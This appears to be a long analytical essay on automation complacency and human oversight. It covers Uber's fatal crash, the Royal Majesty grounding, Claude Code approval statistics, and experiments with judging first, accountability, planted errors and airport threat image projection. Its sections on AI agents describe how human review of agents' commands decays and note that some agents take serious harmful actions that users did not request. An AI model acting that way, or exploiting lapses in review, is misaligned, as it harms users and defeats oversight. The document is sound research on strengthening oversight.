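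It is less clear why she was distracted. The NTSB ruled out fatigue, inexperience and ignorance of how the system worked, and called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". She had completed the route 73 times under computer control, which may have convinced her that she rarely needed to intervene. But people also look at their phones while driving ordinary cars. If footage showed her looking at her phone just as much when she drove manually, trust in the automation would be a poor explanation.

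Workload doesn't explain the driver's inattention well either. About five months before the crash, Uber had stopped putting a second operator in each car and had given the driver that operator's job of noting unusual events. The job sometimes required her to look away from the road at a tablet. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but its data showed that she had not.

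The NTSB also blamed Uber's management. The company had cameras in its cars but rarely reviewed the footage, and when it did, it was usually because someone had reported a possible violation. Even so, it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Nobody had reported this operator, and she had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017 based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative. Those criteria may reveal little about how closely someone watches the road.

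Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 versions of the crash and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Switching it off made the operator's attention more important, but Uber did little to check that she was watching the road.

### How hindsight turns a missed cue into complacency

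Investigators who know where a ship ran aground can easily pick out the signs that it was heading there, but the second officer had to recognize them among everything else he saw and heard. The yellow light, for example, now looks like a warning, but it could have reassured him, because the buoys in the shipping lane also flashed yellow and his map showed the ship between two of them.

The second officer's failure to act on other cues is harder to excuse. The red lights were on Nantucket radio towers that ships in the lane can't normally see, and he knew that he had not seen the second buoy. The NTSB also found some failures easier to excuse than others. It thought it reasonable that he did not respond when a fishing boat radioed a cruise ship at a position about 17 miles from where he believed he was, because the call wasn't urgent and came in the middle of a conversation in Portuguese.

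A second problem is that investigations start with accidents. Suppose officers fail to compare their two receivers on nine voyages out of ten, and almost all of those ships arrive safely. An investigator who finds that one ship's officers skipped the comparison before a grounding has explained why the error went unnoticed, but has not shown that these officers were less careful than others. Showing that would require records from uneventful voyages.

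It also helps to decide, before any accident happens, what counts as an adequate check. On the *Royal Majesty*, company rules required officers to check the position at least every 30 minutes but didn't tell them how or require them to compare the receivers, so they could follow the rules without doing a useful check. The NTSB had a better standard in the traditional practice of using at least two independent sources of position. That standard did not depend on knowing how the voyage ended.

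Later reports can also relabel an accident. The 1997 report attributed the grounding to overreliance and cited the 1993 flight-simulation experiment as evidence that people monitor automation poorly. The NTSB's 2019 report listed both the experiment and the grounding as evidence of automation complacency. The two are not fully independent, because investigators had used the experiment to help interpret the grounding. Critics who call complacency a folk model object to this sort of relabeling, but the officers did fail to cross-check, whichever label is used.

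### How often people approve an AI agent's requests

Records of ordinary work avoid part of this problem because they include the days when nothing went wrong. Coding agents generate many such records because they often ask the user's permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

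Anthropic suggests that many users click "approve" by reflex. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue", meaning people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The name is misleading if the cause is habit, which a night's sleep would not change. Comparing users' first approvals in the morning with their last ones the evening before would help show whether tiredness matters.

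Many users have stopped reviewing individual commands. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests turned off, and 62% of users have at some point turned them off or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which can change or delete files. The 97% figure therefore leaves out everything that people have approved in advance. If users exempt mostly routine commands, the remaining requests should be riskier, and attentive users should reject more of them.

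People also approve more freely as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news article on an Anthropic study, reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people who have used the agent for roughly 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps versus 5% for new users.

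Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each step before it happens, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The experienced users' approach could be a sensible way to divide attention, or it could be complacency if they notice problems too late, such as after the agent has deleted a file that can't be recovered. The interruption rate can't show which is true, because it doesn't include errors that nobody noticed.

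The rise may also have more ordinary explanations. Claude Code originally asked for approval of every action unless the user changed the settings, so Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) notes that part of the rise may come from people configuring the tool as they prefer. People who distrust the agent are also unlikely to use it 750 times, so the more experienced group may include more people who trusted it from the start.

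### What an approval rate can and cannot show

An approval rate is informative only if we also know how often the system is wrong. Suppose a system makes an error on 2% of items, and its reviewers reject 0.2%. In 10,000 items, there are 200 errors and 20 rejections. Even if every rejection is correct, the reviewers catch only 10% of the errors. If half of the rejections are mistaken, they catch 5%.

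In general, if *p* is the system's error rate and *R* is the override rate:

catch rate ≤ R / p

When *R* is larger than *p*, the formula sets no useful limit, because a catch rate can't exceed 100% anyway. If the system in the example were wrong on only 0.1% of items, 10,000 items would contain ten errors, and the same 20 rejections could include all ten or none.

Claude Code users reject 3% of permission requests. The table shows what this rate could mean, depending on how many requests deserve rejection.

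| Requests that deserve rejection | Number in 1,000 | Most that users could be catching | Fewest that users could be catching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 1 (100%) | 0 |
| 1% | 10 | 10 (100%) | 0 |
| 3% | 30 | 30 (100%) | 0 |
| 10% | 100 | 30 (30%) | 0 |
| 30% | 300 | 30 (10%) | 0 |

A 97% approval rate is consistent with excellent reviewing if few requests are bad, but it is equally consistent with useless reviewing, in which people reject 3% of requests for reasons unrelated to danger.

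The comparison with plans is ambiguous in the same way. People may reject more plans because they read them more carefully. But they may also reject a plan that has nothing wrong with it because they wanted something different, and rejecting it is an easy way to ask for another. Someone who has studied a plan may also feel less need to examine each command that carries it out.

A direct test of checking requires errors the experimenter already knows about. When Anthropic inserted a dangerous command into a coding study, paid testers caught it 13.6% of the time, which is much stronger evidence of poor checking than the approval rate.

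Anthropic also compared real sessions, all flagged by its safety systems, in which users either approved actions manually or used auto mode, where software checks each action and blocks those it classifies as risky. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto-mode sessions. An AI model graded how severe the harm was and how clearly the user had asked for it.

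This comparison is more useful than a count of clicks because it measures outcomes. But users were not randomly assigned to a mode, and some may have chosen manual approval because their work was riskier. The figures also cover only flagged sessions from accounts that had agreed to share data. Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish them, since it was making auto mode the default for many customers. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

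### Too much to review

Reviewers at work can miss errors for reasons other than complacency. Suppose a software firm orders its developers to double their output with AI, and the number of proposed code changes doubles. If the reviewers' total time stays the same, each change gets half as much review time, and even a reviewer who distrusts the AI may have to skim.

The firm could check what share of its changes it later reverts. If that share did not rise, that would be some evidence against a collapse in quality, since many serious defects should eventually lead someone to revert the change that caused them. But if the firm now makes twice as many changes, a constant share means twice as many reverts, such as 40 out of 2,000 instead of 20 out of 1,000.

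The share of reverted changes also leaves out defects that nobody notices, which may stay in the code for years, and faulty changes that developers repair instead of reverting. Overloaded reviewers could therefore miss more defects without raising that share. To separate time pressure from complacency, the firm could give some reviewers fewer changes and see whether they used the extra time to look more closely.

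### Skills that fade with use of AI

A reviewer may also lose the skill that checking requires. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centers performed without AI before and after the centers introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones.

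Chance alone is unlikely to produce a difference that large in about 1,400 examinations. The later examinations had no AI output, so the doctors could not have been trusting it. They may have become less skilled at searching, or got used to waiting for the software to point something out. But the study was not a randomized trial, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain some of the fall.

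If the doctors did lose skill, warning them about complacency would not be enough. A doctor who looks carefully at every image could still miss a growth she would once have recognized.

### Whether the design of AI agents makes reviewers worse

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that complacency, overload and loss of skill also reinforce one another, which they summarize as "oversight degrades the overseer". In their view, the way companies design AI agents is partly responsible.

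They argue that a programmer who uses an agent wants to finish her own work but must also judge whether each of the agent's actions is safe. To judge well, she has to keep track of its plan, the tools it has chosen, what it has already done and what might go wrong next. The agent produces this information faster than she can read it, and it may be scattered across several parts of the system. Approving the next request lets her return to her own work.

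The more a person delegates to an AI agent, the less she practices the skills she needs to spot its mistakes, and the less she knows about the current state of the work when she suddenly has to intervene. Bainbridge made this argument about process operators, but here it applies to people who may never have learned to do the agent's job themselves. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers often train AI models on human feedback. If people approve bad work because they can no longer judge it, that training could reinforce the agents' mistakes.

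They also cite a study in which experienced developers trusted an agent to follow its plan and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. This may help explain why Claude Code users reject so many plans and so few commands. Checking the plan is a reasonable shortcut if the agent follows it, but otherwise the user has carefully checked the wrong thing, much as the ship's officers plotted positions from the faulty receiver.

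Research on automation supports the position paper's claim that people monitor reliable systems poorly, and the approval records are at least consistent with it. The paper has weaker evidence that months of using agents make people worse at overseeing them. Much of that evidence comes from other kinds of AI use, such as writing essays, or from developers' descriptions of their own experience.

It is also unclear how much of the problem comes from the design of agents and how much from the amount of work people give them. A clearer display could help a programmer who can't find the important command among hundreds of routine ones. It would help less if the programmer has 200 changes to approve by the end of the day, or no longer understands the code.

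## Trials of deliberate checks

A programmer can approve 200 changes without reading any of them, because approving takes only a click. A deliberate check requires her to do something else before approving. Researchers have tried four main kinds of check, and each would change a radiologist's job differently.

If the tool hides its report until the reviewer has recorded her own reading, she has to look at the scan without knowing the tool's answer. A checklist might instead require her to confirm that she has looked along the inside of the skull and compared the scan with the patient's last one. This reminds her where to look, but she can tick the boxes without looking. She could also test for an error by viewing the scan again at a contrast setting that makes thin bleeds stand out, but for that she needs some idea of how the tool could be wrong. The hospital might also ask her to justify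 her approvals to a colleague, which gives her a reason to check carefully but no method for doing so.

### Deciding before the answer appears

Cognitive forcing might have helped the teachers and physicians who saw a grade or classification before forming their own view. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) provided early evidence that the technique can help people who work with AI.

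The 199 participants, recruited online, were asked to improve the meals in a series of photographs. For each meal, they picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavor. A simulated AI made suggestions and explained them. In a quarter of the questions, it failed to recognize the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different one. Participants could notice this by comparing the AI's list of ingredients with the photograph.

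Each participant completed two rounds with different designs. In the ordinary designs, the AI's suggestion appeared immediately. In the cognitive forcing designs, participants either decided first and could change their answer after seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or clicked a button if they wanted to see it. Some rounds had no AI. The table shows how well people chose the ingredient to remove.

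| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

With cognitive forcing, people were right more than three times as often when the AI was wrong, but they still did much worse than people who had no AI. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, so they must have been right less often when the AI was right, by a rough calculation about 67% of the time instead of 72%. If we count every departure from the AI's suggestion as a flag, d′ rises from about 0.2 to 0.5 and c falls from about 0.5 to 0.2, which means people became somewhat better at telling good suggestions from bad ones and also more willing to reject both.

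The three forcing designs did not differ significantly. Waiting half a minute may therefore help about as much as committing to an answer, although the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate difference.

Buçinca and colleagues also found that people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more from cognitive forcing. When the AI was wrong, these people chose both the right ingredient to remove and the best replacement 11% of the time with cognitive forcing and 2% without it. For everyone else, the rise from 3% to 6% could have been chance. Both groups improved by a similar amount at choosing the ingredient to remove, so the gap came from the harder task of choosing the best replacement.

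Participants earned $2.50 for about 15 minutes' work and had no special knowledge of nutrition. The experiment is good evidence that cognitive forcing helps people who might otherwise barely look. A radiologist already knows her field and has a reason to care, so she may have less to gain.

### Physicians and a failing AI

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested the same idea on people with medical training. They describe their 48 participants as physicians, but 37.5% were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced physicians. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of images of the sound, and could replay each recording as often as they liked.

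An AI also classified each recording. Half of the participants saw its answer before making their own judgment. The other half first gave their own judgment and their confidence in it, then saw the AI's answer and could change their judgment.

The experimenters told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier testing. In fact, they set it to be correct on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with images from a different recording, as a further sign that the system was failing.

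Participants' accuracy after seeing the AI's answer fell from 81.45% in the first block to 58.33% in the last. Making a judgment before seeing the AI's answer did not prevent the decline. In the last block, people who judged first were right 52.08% of the time, compared with 64.58% for those who saw the AI's answer first. There were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong, so participants were right whenever they disagreed with it. These percentages are therefore also the rates at which they caught its errors.

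The groups' results changed differently across the four blocks, in a pattern that chance alone would seldom produce. In the last block, people who judged first did 12.5 points worse, with a margin of error of about 14 points based on the spread of scores. This gap is weak evidence that judging first does harm but better evidence against a benefit, since even the favorable end of the range gives people who judged first an advantage of only about two points.

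Only 12.5% of participants, three in each group, reported without prompting that the AI was getting worse. When the experimenters asked directly about changes in the system, the figure rose to 37.5%.

The people who judged first had an extra clue, because they could see how often the AI's answers differed from their own. Suppose a reviewer judges 80% of recordings correctly on her own, and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. The table shows what she should expect in each block of ten recordings.

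| AI's reliability | Disagreements in ten recordings | Share of disagreements in which she is right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.6 | 31% |
| 60% | 4.4 | 73% |
| 50% | 5.0 | 80% |
| 0% | 8.0 | 100% |

If the AI really were 96% accurate, she would be right in only 14% of disagreements, so it would be sensible to defer to it at first. But as the disagreements accumulate, she should suspect that either the AI or her own hearing has become less reliable.

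Among participants who judged before seeing the AI's answer, the accuracy of those first judgments stayed stable, but confidence in them fell. Trust in the AI also fell, but more slowly. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the 96% figure made participants question their own judgment instead of the AI's.

The most likely explanation for the listeners' errors is automation bias, meaning that they formed a judgment, often a correct one, and then gave the AI's answer too much weight. Their stable accuracy is evidence against fatigue, because tired listeners should have become worse at classifying heart sounds by themselves. Overconfidence doesn't fit either, because they had too little confidence in judgments that were as good as before. Complacency doesn't explain the errors well, because they had listened to each recording before the AI could influence them.

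This argument rests on only 24 people, because nobody recorded a first judgment in the other group. Schlicker and colleagues selected 40 recordings, but they write that each block contained "the same ten trials" in random order. They may mean that every participant heard the same set within a given block. But if the same ten recordings recurred in all four blocks, practice could have kept accuracy steady and hidden some of the effect of tiredness.

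The mismatched images make the last block harder to interpret because they could have confused people or made them more willing to defer. However, people's first judgments, which they made while seeing the same mismatched images, did not become significantly less accurate. Their confidence had also fallen by the third block, before the mismatches began.

Schlicker and colleagues propose two ways to judge whether human oversight works. The person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. In the first block, participants did worse than the AI. In the later blocks, they did better than the AI but worse than people judging without it. A hospital that compared its doctors only with the failing AI would have concluded that oversight was working.

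The heart-sound result differs from the meal result and conflicts with the earlier luggage-screening experiments, in which advice helped rushed people only if it came after their own assessment. Participants judging meals may have had little reason to look closely until the design made them do so, whereas those in the heart-sound experiment probably listened anyway. If so, judging first helps reviewers who would otherwise not examine the case, but does little for those who examine it and then defer to the advice.

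### A warning about a particular answer

Another trial gave physicians more information instead of asking them to decide first. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 72 AI-trained physicians to two groups. All assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors that could matter to a patient.

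One group of physicians saw only ChatGPT's recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a traffic-light color. The ratings were averages from three other language models of different families. Assessors who did not know which group each physician was in then scored the physicians' reasoning.

Physicians who saw the extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The result is more encouraging than that of the heart-sound experiment, but it supports a different kind of intervention. A red light gives a physician a reason beyond her own opinion to doubt a particular recommendation, which judging first does not.

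The trial can't show whether the physicians thought harder or just had better information. The 7.6-point gain also combines cases with right and wrong recommendations, so some of it could have come from making better use of good advice. The benchmark figure and the lights appeared together, but the lights seem more likely to have helped, since the 96% figure in the heart-sound experiment may have encouraged people to defer.

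The lights would be less useful where errors are rare. Suppose a light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of correct ones. If half of the recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, 89% of red lights are justified. If only 2% are wrong, 14% of red lights are justified, and a physician could soon learn to ignore them. She could also become complacent about green lights, which would be dangerous when all the models make the same mistake.

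### Warnings, instructions and checklists

Telling reviewers to check costs much less than redesigning a system, but it seems to do little by itself. A second experiment in *Automation* put 144 students, alone or in pairs, in a flight simulation with an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond. The aid gave six wrong directives and failed to announce six events. The students knew their gauges and map were always accurate, so they could have caught every error by checking them.

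Some students learned in training that they could verify the aid's directives, and others learned that they had to. A third group also learned about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" with every directive.

Students followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong directives after ordinary training, 3.31 after being told they must verify, and 2.59 after training about the errors. Only the training about errors made a significant difference. The on-screen prompt had no effect on how many wrong directives they followed. None of these measures reduced errors of omission, which averaged 1.85 out of six.

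The prompt didn't help the students choose what to check, because it came with both correct and wrong directives. It also appeared only when the aid gave a directive, so it couldn't remind anyone to look when the aid missed an event. A hospital checklist that opened only when the tool reported a bleed would have the same problem.

In *Check the box!* (2023), Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues found a similar contrast among people who used an AI-based dashboard to choose job applicants. People who had read about possible system errors checked the applicants' information more thoroughly, but those who had read that they were responsible for the decision did not. People who checked more also chose more suitable applicants, though this could be partly because they were more conscientious.

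In both experiments, people responded better to information about how a system fails than to a reminder of their duty. A warning that a scan-reading tool tends to miss thin bleeds, unlike a reminder to be careful, gives a reviewer something specific to look for.

The evidence on checklists is less direct. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical research suggesting that aids used at the moment of decision, such as checklists and pauses for thought, improve diagnosis more than teaching doctors about biases. This seems to conflict with the flight simulation, in which teaching about errors was the only measure that worked. But those students were taught about the specific errors they would face, just before the task. The medical research also concerns doctors making a diagnosis rather than looking for mistakes in a machine's answer.

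A checklist's wording probably affects how much it helps. A radiologist can tick "I have reviewed the images" without looking at them, but would find it harder to answer "What has changed since the last scan?" without opening both scans.

### Having to justify a decision

Accountability might make reviewers want to check. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in 2000 that people relied less on a faulty automated aid if they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar benefit among 52 undergraduates in a simulated combat task. Only the students who were not held accountable made more identification errors with an aid that was 60% reliable than with one that was 80% reliable.

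The results from professional pilots are less clear. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that holding airline pilots accountable in simulated flights had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Professional pilots may already feel so responsible that an experimenter can add little. Careful pilots may also be more likely both to feel accountable and to check, so the feeling itself may not improve checking.

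The same difficulty affects a larger set of six experiments, which Le and Kunz report in *When humans stop thinking*. The 1,370 participants, including 160 people who worked in retail, played employees who had to review something an AI had written. In one experiment, participants accepted or rejected four social media posts for a clothing shop. Two of the posts contained errors, such as a claim that the shop was open around the clock.

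One group read instructions to verify the posts thoroughly and justify their decisions to their manager. The other group read that they needed to do only basic checks and that the posts would go to the client without a manager's review. Later experiments used similar instructions for other tasks, such as approving a refund report that didn't mention a missing charger.

In all six experiments, people who felt less accountable scored higher on a measure of complacency. In the first three, people with higher scores were more likely to accept wrong output. In the experiment with the posts, these people were no more likely than others to accept the correct ones, so their mistakes did not come from a general readiness to approve.

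These results don't establish that making people accountable reduces errors. The main analyses compared people by how accountable they felt rather than by the instructions they received, so differences in conscientiousness could again explain the pattern. After adjusting for complacency scores, felt accountability had no significant link with accepting wrong output in the first three experiments. This would be expected if accountability reduced errors only by reducing complacency, but also if conscientious people scored well on every measure. The instructions also differed in how much checking they asked for, so it is hard to isolate the effect of having to answer to a manager.

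In the refund experiment, low accountability was clearly linked to complacency only when the procedure was complicated and participants read that they had other urgent tasks. In the other conditions, the link was weaker and could have been due to chance. The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect that greater accountability would much help an unhurried reviewer with a single task.

### Which checks produce new evidence

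A check produces new evidence if a wrong output would probably give a different result from a right one. Let p be the chance that an output is wrong before the check, and let m be the share of wrong outputs that pass it. If right outputs always pass, the chance that an output is wrong after it has passed is

p × m / (p × m + 1 − p)

Suppose 2% of an AI agent's programs are wrong. If a programmer reruns the example that came with the task, and 90% of wrong programs would pass, a pass lowers the chance of an error only from 2% to 1.8%. If she instead runs a test that only 10% of wrong programs would pass, a pass lowers it to 0.2%. She may feel equally reassured by either pass, like the programmers who relied on generic checks.

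The best test depends on which error is likely. The gym program's mistake with refunds, for example, would not have shown up in any number of ordinary charges. Reviewers therefore need to know how a system tends to fail, and the training in the flight simulation may have worked partly because it taught them this.

Judging first also produces new evidence if the reviewer makes different mistakes from the system. If both tend to overlook thin bleeds, their agreement that a scan is clear is only weak evidence that it contains none. A second person's reading has the same limitation. An AI's check of its own work is likely to be even less informative, because whatever caused the first error may also affect the check.

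Having to justify an approval can give a reviewer a reason to look for new evidence about the output. But the requirement doesn't produce that evidence itself, and she could also spend the time preparing a good explanation for accepting the system's answer.

Good evidence helps little if the reviewer ignores it, as many people in the heart-sound experiment apparently did. A hospital could decide in advance what a doctor should do when she disagrees with the AI, such as listening again and then asking a colleague. It could also keep its own count of disagreements, which would make a rise from about three in ten to eight in ten easy to see, even if each doctor thought her own judgment was slipping. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed than busy physicians to detect a failing system.

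### When a check becomes routine

Reviewers can keep completing a check after it has stopped being useful. This is most likely when they do the same thing for every item, nearly always get the same result and can finish without looking at the item.

A radiologist could record "no bleed" every time before opening the tool's report, without looking at the scans. If 5% of the scans show a bleed, her first readings would still be right 95% of the time. The hospital would discover the problem only if it checked her accuracy separately on the scans with bleeds.

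Le and Kunz argue that following a procedure can give people an illusion of diligence. They tested this with a warranty claim in which a letter written by AI blamed the customer's power supply, although the diagnostic report pointed to a possible fault in the television. Some participants read that the company would judge them on whether they followed its procedure, and others read that it would judge them on the result. People with higher complacency scores were more inclined to make errors when judged on procedure, but not when judged on results.

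This fits the hourly position plots on the *Royal Majesty*. But judging people by results works only if someone discovers the results. Wright (2026), in *The silent threat of AI complacency*, reports a more practical suggestion from Le and Kunz, that employees should expect someone to ask what they reviewed and why they approved it. The answers would be more informative if the questioner chose the items afterwards, so that employees couldn't prepare for only a few.

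The experiments were too short to show how quickly checks become routine. A 30-second wait may encourage someone to study a photograph of a meal during a 15-minute session, but after six months the same person might spend the wait reading email.

### What a check costs in time

Schlicker and colleagues acknowledge that physicians need more time for a diagnosis when they have to judge first. Even a compulsory wait of 30 seconds adds 100 minutes over 200 items, and this time pressure may lead reviewers who have to finish by the end of the day to rush the checking itself.

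The benefit depends on how many more errors the check catches. Suppose recording a first reading takes a radiologist two minutes per scan and raises her catch rate from 60% to 80%. If the tool is wrong on 0.5% of scans, she catches one more error in every 1,000 scans and spends about 33 extra hours doing so. That time would be worth spending to catch a dangerous bleed, but not a $500 invoice error.

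An organization could reserve slow checks for cases where an error would do the most harm or where the system often fails. This would save time, but reviewers might treat the remaining items as safe. Requiring slow checks on a random sample of those items too would help show whether errors were getting through.

Reviewers may also resist the checks that help them most. Buçinca and colleagues found that people gave the least favorable ratings to the designs that most reduced their reliance on wrong suggestions. An organization that asks reviewers which procedure they prefer could easily choose one that catches fewer errors.

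## Planted errors, feedback and practice with failures

A hospital can't tell whether a compulsory second look catches anything unless it knows where some of the errors are. One way to know is to put them there. For the radiologist who reviews a bleed-detection tool, a planted-error program could work like this:

1. Staff choose realistic errors, ideally ones the tool has really made, such as a thin bleed that it missed and a surgeon later found.
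2. They put the scan and the tool's mistaken report into her ordinary queue, at a time she can't predict and with nothing to mark it as a test.
3. Software records whether she flags the error. It also records how often she flags correct reports, because a catch rate alone can't distinguish skill from suspicion.
4. Once she has decided, she sees whether she was right.
5. If she approves the planted report, the software removes it before it can reach a patient's file.

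The last step needs the most care when approval takes effect immediately. If a tester plants a dangerous command among a coding agent's requests, the software has to block the command even if the user clicks "approve".

A hospital can use planted errors to measure a reviewer's catch rate, because it knows how many it planted. Planting errors also makes errors less rare, which should weaken the prevalence effect, the tendency to miss a larger share of errors when they are rare. It can also correct overconfidence, because the reviewer learns about errors she approved, which ordinary work seldom reveals.

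These uses of planted errors conflict. A hospital that only wants to measure a reviewer's performance should plant few errors, so that the test doesn't change how she works. Making errors less rare takes many more. Suppose the tool is wrong on five scans in every 1,000. Planting 20 errors raises the share of errors in her queue from 0.5% to about 2.5%. Raising it to 10% takes 106 planted errors, and matching the 50% common in laboratory experiments takes 990, which would nearly double her work.

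### Measuring the catch rate

Suppose the radiologist catches 24 of 30 planted errors, a catch rate *H* of 80%. Luck could easily have moved that figure up or down. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty, is

(*H* + *k*²/2*n* ± *k*√(*H*(1 − *H*)/*n* + *k*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *k*²/*n*)

where *n* is the number of planted errors and *k* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Here it comes to (0.864 ± 0.157) / 1.128, or from 62.7% to 90.5%.

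That range is too wide for ranking colleagues. Two radiologists who each catch 80% of errors in the long run would still differ by three or more catches about 40% of the time, so their manager might see scores of 80% and 90%. The hospital would need about 200 planted errors per person to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a radiologist who catches 80% of errors from one who catches 90%. At one planted error per working day, that would take about ten months.

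Thirty errors are still enough to expose serious overconfidence. If a reviewer believes she catches 90% of errors but catches only 15 of 30, the interval is 33% to 67%, well below her estimate. The hospital can also pool its radiologists' results. If ten radiologists together catch 240 of 300 planted errors, the team's interval is 75% to 84%.

Planted errors can also help identify why a reviewer misses errors. If a radiologist catches 27 of 30 planted errors when she reads the scans alone but 15 of 30 with the tool's report in front of her, lack of skill is not the main problem. If she catches them in the morning and misses them at the end of a shift, fatigue is a more likely cause.

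*Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* compares students who worked with and without an automated aid in a life-support simulation. Of the 42 with the aid, 18 accepted its single wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 without it diagnosed the same fault correctly. Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading needed to verify the diagnosis.

### Threat image projection at airports

Many airports plant errors every day with threat image projection, software that adds a prerecorded picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The threat exists only on the screen, so missing it harms nobody. According to Hofer and Schwaninger's *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, a screener who doesn't react in time sees a message that she missed a projected image. She also sees a message when she catches one or raises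 an alarm on a bag where the software projected nothing.

Airports use the records to monitor screeners. Hofer and Schwaninger examined when the records are good enough to judge individual screeners and favored pooling the data, which makes sense because small tests produce wide intervals.

Screeners have reported that they sometimes catch a projected threat because it looks artificial. If they learn to search for fakes, the catch rate no longer measures how well they find real threats, and the practice could make them worse at it.

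In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) estimated how much these artifacts matter. They took 600 images with projected threats from a large European airport and showed them to 83 professional screeners, sometimes with the threat and sometimes without. Other screeners had already rated how artificial each image looked.

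Threats were easier to find when they lay at an odd angle to everything around them, but not when they seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. A screener may notice the second flaw only after finding the threat.

Almost one projected threat image in six had an odd angle. Riz à Porta and colleagues estimate that without these angles, the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%. Screeners there caught 88% of projected threats, far more than the share with odd angles, so they can't have been relying mainly on the angles.

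Simple bags distort the measurement more. The software often projected threats onto loose items in a tray or into simple bags, whereas a terrorist would probably choose a cluttered one. When the researchers left out the simple images, the catch rate fell by about ten percentage points. Projecting more threats into complex bags would make the test harder and the images more convincing, since artifacts appeared in 24% of all images but in only 6% of those with at least moderately complex baggage. An airport could also prepare complete fake images in advance and discard the unconvincing ones, but only where screeners can't see the bag itself.

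These estimates depend on the assumptions of a statistical model, because the researchers did not vary the artifacts experimentally. They also did not compare screeners who work with and without planted threats, so the study does not show that these threats make people better at finding real bombs. It is still good evidence about how well planted threats measure detection.

Screeners may miss real threats much more often than planted ones. Screeners at the European airport missed about 12% of projected threats, but *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a report of baggage screeners missing as many as 95% of targets. The two figures come from different people and different tests, so the gap may be only partly due to planted threats being easy to spot. Still, an airport would be unwise to assume that screeners catch 88% of real bombs.

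### Bursts of frequent targets

If it is impractical to make errors common all day, an organization can concentrate them in short bursts. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, including forcing them to respond more slowly and adding other, more common targets. Only one increased detection, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. In that method, people alternated between short periods with frequent targets and feedback after each image on whether they were right, and longer periods with rare targets and no feedback.

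The bursts also increased false alarms, which suggests that people became more willing to report a target, not better at recognizing one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) also describes the benefit as a looser criterion for reporting targets that lasted into the following period of rare targets.

The reluctant and even-handed reviewers invented in the first section differ only in their criterion, so comparing them shows how many false flags such a change could add. Out of 1,000 outputs, the even-handed reviewer catches seven more errors than the reluctant one but raises 134 more false flags, or about 19 for each extra catch.

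Feedback can also make the prevalence effect worse. Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people's criterion for reporting a target was about 1.8 standard deviations stricter when targets were rare, with no reliable change in sensitivity. The shift was about one standard deviation larger in experiments that gave feedback after every item than in experiments that gave none.

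The likely reason is that when targets are rare, almost all feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. A radiologist who learned the truth about every scan would see the tool be right hundreds of times for every time it failed. Threat image projection avoids most of this confirming feedback because screeners see no message when they correctly clear a harmless bag.

The comparison is limited because experiments with and without feedback may have differed in other ways, and because fewer than half of the eligible results came with usable data. Smaller studies also tended to report larger shifts, so the true effect may be smaller.

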